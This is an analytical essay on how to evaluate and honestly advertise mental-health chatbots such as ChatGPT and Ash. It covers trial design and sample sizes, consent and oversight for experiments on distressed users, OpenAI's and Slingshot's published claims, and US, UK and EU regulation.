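
Asking "Would you like to write a plan for the next few hours?" respects the user and takes only a moment. It helps when the right answer depends on what the person wants or already has, such as a plan written with their therapist. But it is a poor way to settle whether a chatbot's plan prevents suicide attempts, because users know even less about that than the experts do.

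Letting users choose between designs is most defensible when each option has serious expert support. Freedman thought it wrong to offer patients a treatment that the doctor considers inferior, even if they would consent to it. Likewise, a company can't justify a design that every expert considers worse by making it optional.

#### Staged release

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a staged approach at Slingshot AI, a small company that makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied conversations and proposed new instructions for the chatbot, which clinicians reviewed. The company then tested the new versions against the current one on real users for about 48 hours. It excluded any version that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, and could automatically restore the old version if monitoring showed that crisis handling had worsened.

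Among the remaining versions, the company adopted the one that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, provided it beat the current version. Added together, the winners' results suggested a 29.4% rise in next-day return over the eight cycles. But the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck, and after correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimated the gain at 13.2%. Only two of the cycles gave convincing results on their own.

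The safety checks are useful, but next-day return is a poor measure of whether people are getting better. Zhu and colleagues chose it because the company can record it automatically, whereas many users do not answer symptom surveys. They also cite research linking heavier use of Ash with greater improvement in depression, but people who are already improving may be more willing to keep using the app. A safety plan that worked might also lead someone to stay with a friend and not return to the app the next day, which the company would count as a failure.

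Slingshot did not keep a lasting comparison group on the original instructions, because its policy forbids leaving users on a version if staff have a "strong conviction" that it is worse. By Freedman's standard, the company would also have to ask whether informed outside clinicians would share that conviction. They might not if the main evidence was that users returned the next day. Without such a group, the company can't measure the combined effect of the changes on users' health over several months.

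A better staged release of the safety plan would begin with simulated users, then move to a few hundred consenting adults with staff watching for danger, then to a randomised trial. Before each stage, the company should write down which results would stop the release and who has the power to stop it. It should also limit how often staff check for success. Checking five times at evenly spaced points, with the usual 5% threshold each time, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Setting a stricter threshold at each check can correct for this.

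For the safety plan, the most sensible policy combines several of these rules. Everyone gets the crisis line, users about to act get emergency help first, and a randomised trial tests the plan on other adults, who can decline it. If no trial is possible, the developer has to decide by expected benefit and be open about how much of that estimate is a guess.

### How many people a trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. They also usually use a 5% significance level, which means a one-in-20 chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a suicide attempt, a standard formula with those settings is:

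people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the feature and p₂ is the rate with it. The table shows two outcomes that the feature cuts by a quarter:

| | More common outcome | Rare outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without the feature | 2% | 0.01% |
| Rate with the feature | 1.5% | 0.0075% |
| People needed per group | About 10,800 | About 2.2 million |
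| Expected cases without the feature | 216 | 220 |
| Expected cases with the feature | 162 | 165 |

Studying the rare outcome takes about 200 times as many people but almost the same number of cases (people who have the outcome), roughly 380 across both groups. Researchers learn mainly from these cases, so they may learn very little from a huge trial with only a handful of them.

#### Large companies

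By OpenAI's estimate, about 1.5 million of a billion weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many more probably have suicidal thoughts without a plan. A company of that size could fairly easily find the 21,600 participants needed for the more common outcome.

Learning what happened to the participants would be harder. If only half answered a follow-up survey, the company would have to enrol about 43,200 people, and those who did not answer might include people who had died. For the rare outcome, the difference between the groups is one person in 40,000, so a slight imbalance in who replied could hide that difference or create a false one.

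The chatbot may also change before the trial ends. A company can reduce this problem by testing a lasting feature, such as the offer of a safety plan, and keeping everything else the same for both groups when it updates the model.

#### Small developers

If 2% of people would otherwise attempt suicide during a trial, a developer with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect a reduction only if the feature lowered that rate to about 0.6% or less, which would be an extraordinary effect. Finding no significant difference in such a trial would therefore provide little evidence about whether the feature works or is safe.

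Smaller trials can still detect differences in depression. A developer needs only about 140 people per group to detect a two-point difference on the PHQ-9 questionnaire, if changes in people's scores have a standard deviation of about six points. The same trial could also measure whether users contacted a friend or a crisis service. Several small companies could test the same feature in the same way and combine their results.

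#### Rare harms

A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that a tool is safe when few people have used it. If 3,000 people use a chatbot and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 1,000. On a service with 100 million users, that rate would mean serious harm to 100,000 people.

Developers will have to make many decisions about rare harms without evidence from a trial. They can enforce a strict minimum standard, investigate individual cases and share reports with other companies. They should not rely on good test scores instead, because *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* reports that no clinical evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has yet been shown to predict what happens to high-risk users.

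### Experimenting on people in distress

Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, randomly showing users different versions of a product. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in such tests on social media do not give consent and rarely know about them. These tests usually carry minimal risk, but one that changes how a chatbot answers a suicidal person may carry more.

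A company that gives a new feature to everyone without first running an experiment exposes more people to any harm it causes and learns less about that harm. Meyer (2019) argues in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that organisations able to randomise often have an ethical obligation to experiment, so that they learn what their policies do.

Users may still object to being part of an experiment. Meyer and her colleagues found that people objected to experiments comparing two policies even when they objected to neither policy. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute this in *Experimentation Aversion*, reporting that the effect disappeared in the seven scenarios they checked once they corrected a statistical problem. A company therefore has no firm evidence that disclosing an experiment would provoke a backlash, and users would have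 good reason to be angry about a secret one.

#### Consent

Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may struggle to take in a consent form, so a company can ask for consent in advance, when people set up an account or in the settings. It should tell them that experts disagree about which response is better, that they will be assigned one at random, and that they can leave without losing access to the chatbot. Those who agree may differ from other users, which limits how widely the results apply, but that limitation is acceptable when the subject is suicide.

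The line between research and routine improvement isn't always clear. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that some researchers treat tests of minor changes to usual care as quality improvement, and that randomisation alone may not make a test research. A company should base the level of consent and review on how a test could affect the user. Changing even one sentence about calling for help may need a lot of both, unlike changing the colour of a button.

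#### Oversight

US federal rules on human research mainly cover federally funded studies and products that the FDA regulates, so a private company can often run these tests without asking an ethics board. Slingshot consulted an independent board, which ruled its study exempt from full review. That exemption normally covers research on existing records that do not identify people. It is less suited to judging whether a company should try a new version of a chatbot on vulnerable users.

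Before a trial of the safety plan begins, an ethics board should review the trial's design. A separate committee should see the results as they arrive and have the power to stop the trial. Its members need to see serious incidents as well as average results, and their pay should not depend on a successful launch.

#### Privacy

To measure suicide attempts, researchers have to contact participants or check their medical and death records, so they need to know who the participants are. Researchers should ask for permission for this separately and store names apart from conversations. The company should also set a date for deleting the data and promise not to use it for advertising or to train models. Slingshot used data from people who had opted in, but agreeing to share conversations does not give researchers permission to check hospital records.

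#### Publishing unfavourable results

Before a trial starts, the company should publicly register its main outcome and analysis plan, then publish the results whatever they show. Zhu and colleagues set a good example by reporting the less flattering 13.2% as well as the 29.4%, and by acknowledging that they had no comparison group. A company has a stronger incentive to stay silent when a feature does harm. If a trial found that writing a safety plan made people less likely to call a crisis line, and the company dropped the feature without publishing the result, another developer could release the same feature to millions of people a month later.

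## What can a company truthfully claim in public?

Companies that have consulted experts or tested their chatbots usually want to tell the public. Most of their statements about mental health make one of four claims, and each is harder to prove than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Experts advised us | Who they were, what they did and whether the company followed their advice |
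| Our chatbot's replies improved | Old and new versions answering the same messages, scored by people who don't know which is which, with failure rates before and after |
| Our users are better off | A randomised trial with an outcome measure and a count of people who got worse |
| Our product treats a condition | Trials in people who have the condition, a benefit large enough to matter to them, and a regulator's authorisation where the law requires it |

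A company can often support the first two claims within weeks. It misleads people when it words those claims to sound like the third or fourth. "Developed with psychiatrists" means only that psychiatrists took part, but a worried parent may think it means the product is safe.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement opens by combining the first two claims. It says the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts, "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". A reader could easily think the experts measured that reduction. In fact it is OpenAI's own estimate from real conversations, judged against its own guides. The clinicians who compared replies found a smaller improvement:

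| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Pass rate on automated tests | Fall in test failures | Fall in undesired replies, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |
| **Compared with** | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | The previous GPT-5 | The previous GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

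The 89% comes from counting failures instead of passes. If 27% of replies passed before the update and 92% passed afterwards, failures fell from 73% to 8%. That drop of 65 percentage points is 89% of the original failure rate.

The clinicians' and automated graders' improvement figures can't be compared directly, although the graders' figure is more than twice as large. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, while the graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5, which was only weeks old. The two groups also judged different sets of replies. The clinicians' smaller figure is puzzling, because one might expect a larger improvement over the older model. The clinicians may have been stricter, or the August version of GPT-5 may have handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI could settle this by having clinicians rate all three models'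 replies to the same messages.

A percentage fall also does not show how many bad replies remain. A 39% fall could mean a drop from 50 undesired replies in 100 to about 30, or from 5 to about 3. OpenAI did not publish the rates of undesired replies that clinicians found, or the rates in real use. It warned that it chose difficult test conversations, so their failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

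None of these figures measures how many people came to harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 undesired replies in a week, of which 990 are clumsy and 10 are dangerous. An update that removed 650 of the clumsy replies would cut undesired replies by 65% and leave all the dangerous ones. An update that removed only the 10 dangerous replies would cut the total by just 1%, but it might do far more good. Even a company that counted dangerous replies separately would not know from that count what users did after reading them.

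The narrower claim that replies improved has some outside support. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT and three rivals had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions in young people. In later tests, Transluce also found large improvements in newer models.

### Altman's claim and Adler's demand for proof

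Thirteen days before OpenAI published these figures, Sam Altman made a much broader claim. He wrote on X that because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", it could now safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases.

"Mitigate" can mean anything from slightly reducing a problem to nearly solving it. If Altman meant that ChatGPT's replies had improved, the figures support him. But the figures do not show how much risk remained, and whether OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions depended on that. The phrase "mental health issues" also suggests that users' health had improved, but OpenAI had measured only ChatGPT's replies.

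After a backlash, Altman said the change was meant to give adults more freedom and was not a retreat from mental-health safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). He described what OpenAI intended to do but did not provide the requested evidence.

Steven Adler, OpenAI's former product safety lead, made that request in his New York Times essay, arguing that if the company believed it was ready to bring back erotica, it should prove it. According to DT Next's version, he wanted regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. He also wrote that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before its April 2025 update for less than $10 in computing power. In remarks reported by GMX, he asked what an ordinary person could do except take AI companies at their word.

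Adler criticised OpenAI for estimating how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking without giving earlier figures for comparison. Earlier figures would help, but a fall in the share of users who mention suicide could mean either that users feel better or that they have stopped confiding in ChatGPT. A useful quarterly report would therefore also give the rate of dangerous replies and the number of serious incidents, using the same definitions each time. Adler did not prove that the problems persisted, but it was reasonable to ask OpenAI for proof because the company had made the claim and held the data.

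### What OpenAI promised for teenagers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched features and settings for users aged 13 to 17, promising "stronger built-in safety protections" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported on more than 4,000 test prompts, about half from before the launch, and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

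| OpenAI's promise | What the testers found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Linked parents receive notifications in "limited high-risk situations" | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, in chats lasting up to an hour | Some accounts may not have been linked for long enough |
| ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings | It named a favourite colour and told a teenager "You don't have to stop talking to me" | It reliably refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play |
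| Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts | OpenAI did not promise a particular frequency |
| Users whom the system estimates to be under 18 get the teen version automatically | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched, even when testers said they were 13 | The system also uses account history, which test accounts may not imitate well |

OpenAI told ABC News that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). It told Common Sense Media that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Common Sense Media found that some of its new accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. This counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the group did not say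 how many such accounts there were.

Common Sense Media believes alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, because its testers received alerts only from accounts they had used for weeks. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so OpenAI's explanation fits the results equally well. A clearer test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then start the conversations.

The group's report helps interpret the two alerts that testers received from 450 prompts. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Sending a parent 251 emails would be too many, and a message can call for a hotline number without justifying an alert. But ChatGPT sent only one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating, then no more as the conversations on those subjects continued. Neither alert showed when the conversation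 had taken place.

OpenAI's objection about linked accounts concerns only the alerts, so it does not explain the friend-like replies or the changes in crisis referrals. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. The share offering any hotline, professional or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%, or about six prompts. The share involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The claim of "stronger protections" was therefore true if measured by how often replies involved a trusted adult, but false if measured by how often they named a hotline.

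The testers compared two periods, so a change to the underlying model could have caused these differences. They also did not calculate how well their raters agreed. Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT its worst rating even though, as ABC News notes, the group receives money from OpenAI.

Much of OpenAI's wording was careful, but parents may remember a simpler promise. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said parents would hear "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". OpenAI never wrote that. But it announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August and did not switch them on until 10 September. It also mentioned the three-hour wait on its help pages only after Common Sense Media had tested the alerts. A more honest announcement would have included the start date and the three-hour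 wait.

### Ash, for therapy or for well-being

Slingshot AI announced its chatbot Ash in a press release titled *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025). In slides for the FDA, however, the company called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" and quoted its website, which says Ash is not designed to treat or diagnose disorders or to replace professional help. The first description appeals to people looking for therapy, and the second helps keep Ash out of the category that needs FDA authorisation.

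The main study of Ash did not test whether the app causes improvement. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they started using it. After ten weeks, their symptoms had fallen by a large amount on average (effect sizes of 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety). But the study had no comparison group, and in the Therabot trial even people on the waiting list improved.

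The researchers argue that the gains were larger than earlier studies found with placebos. That is mildly encouraging, but people in the earlier studies may have differed from Ash's users in many ways. The average also obscures differences between participants, 57.2% of whom the researchers classed as non-responders.

The same research looks better in the slides, which report that 72% of users became less lonely and 75% felt more connected. Slingshot also said in a blog post that Ash had a "striking" effect on people's sense of connection, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). But the slides omit how much less lonely people became. Even if loneliness scores only varied at random, somewhat under half of users would show a decrease.

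ClearHealthCosts also reports that Slingshot said the study showed Ash would not lead people with serious mental-health problems astray. The study cannot support that claim because it excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Clinicians checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for crisis messages that the software had missed and found none. That is a good result, but the software could still be missing crisis messages in up to about one session in 400.

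Two later studies have similar limits. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports small improvements among 1,284 new users after four weeks. Life satisfaction, for example, rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10. The study included only people who answered the four-week survey, so it missed those who had given up on the app. Three of its four authors worked for Slingshot.

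Those users spent a median of 39 hours on Ash in four weeks, or about 84 minutes a day, though the app may have been open but idle for some of that time. According to the slides for the FDA, a well-designed app should discourage extensive use. The median is hard to reconcile with that principle, though Slingshot could reasonably argue that the survey respondents were unusually keen.

*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared an app's active users with people who had registered but were not using it. Active users reported better mental and physical health, but the researchers say the results cannot show cause and effect.

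Aguilar (2025) wrote in a STAT newsletter that the main study had landed "with a thud". A paid consultant to Slingshot acknowledged in The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* that it was not a controlled trial and could not show that Ash improved anyone's health. The researchers now call it a pilot in their title.

Randomised trials can provide stronger evidence. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a randomised trial of another AI app with 1,964 Mexican women, which found a modest improvement in mental health over six months. A company with a result like that could say its users were better off, provided it described who took part.

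### Medical devices, wellness products and Woebot

US law gives companies a reason to describe their products as Slingshot does in its slides. The FDA works out a product's intended use partly from the company's advertising and labels. Under its general-wellness policy, a low-risk app that offers to help people relax or manage stress doesn't need authorisation.

A company can therefore avoid needing FDA authorisation by claiming less, without changing the chatbot. This discourages false claims of treatment, but someone with severe depression can still download a wellness app and use it as therapy. The App Store text for Ash describes it as built "for mental health and emotional support", which a person with depression could easily take as an offer of help with the illness.

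Woebot Health tried the more demanding route of seeking FDA authorisation, for a chatbot to treat postpartum depression. It closed its consumer app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded the company, told STAT that the app closed mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements was costly and difficult. She also said AI was moving faster than the regulator. Woebot's scripted chatbot looked dated beside large language models, but the FDA had not worked out how to authorise a treatment that generates its own replies.

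Woebot's closure shows how the rules can disadvantage a company that wants to prove a medical claim, while general-purpose chatbots answer the same users without needing authorisation. The closure does not show that Woebot was ineffective, since its first trial found a benefit for depression.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI on 6 November 2025. It considered hypothetical products, including a chatbot that a doctor might prescribe for depression, and what evidence and monitoring they would need. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA.

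Later changes mostly loosened the rules for digital health in general. In January 2026, the FDA revised its wellness policy and withdrew its 2017 guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically. BioWorld (2026) wrote that the withdrawal seemed to fit a wider loosening of the rules. Companies that want to claim their software treats an illness still need evidence, but they now have less guidance on what will satisfy the agency.

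### Advertising law and state limits on AI therapy

Companies that avoid FDA review are still subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The FTC requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and generally expects randomised trials for claims about health benefits. It also considers the overall impression an advertisement creates, so even a careful disclaimer may not correct a misleading headline.

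The FTC has applied this rule to software before. In 2016 the makers of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle charges that they had advertised unproven benefits, including protection against memory loss. In a case it finalised in 2025, the FTC objected that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that compares its chatbot to a therapist could face the same objection.

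In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over its safety claims.

Some states restrict AI therapy itself. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's licensing department, told Fortune (2025) that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, which AI cannot truly replicate at present.

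Nevada also prohibits AI providers from claiming that their products can provide mental-health care. California's SB 243 instead regulates how companion chatbots behave, whether or not their makers mention therapy.

These laws make "the first AI designed for therapy" a risky slogan, but they may have less effect on what people discuss with chatbots. Someone in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about a panic attack and receive breathing exercises. If the state pushes out tools marketed as therapy, some of their users may turn to general-purpose chatbots.

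### The UK and the European Union

British and EU regulators also decide whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended purpose. If a company calls an app a wellness product but elsewhere presents it as a way to treat depression, regulators can take the treatment claim into account. EU law prohibits advertising that misleads people about what a medical device does or how safe it is.

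The same product can therefore be available in one country and not another. Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026 over concerns that it broke the country's rules, according to Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a person's medical records, in the US but held it back from the UK and the EU. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reports that OpenAI first had to work through extra compliance measures.

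The rules are still changing. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up a national commission to recommend how to regulate AI in healthcare and planned to publish the recommendations in 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* reports that the agency also runs a programme for testing AI devices with companies and the health service, and announced a new phase in October 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the EU proposed substantial changes to its device law in December 2025. Companies that operate in several countries will need to check their claims against each country's rules.

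### Altman's claim, rewritten

Altman's statement that OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" went well beyond the company's evidence. Using the figures that OpenAI published later that month, he could have written this instead:

> We have changed how GPT-5 responds to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. We estimate that replies in these conversations now fall short of our own standards 65% to 80% less often than in August. Clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. GPT-5 still gives some bad replies, and we do not know whether fewer people are being harmed.
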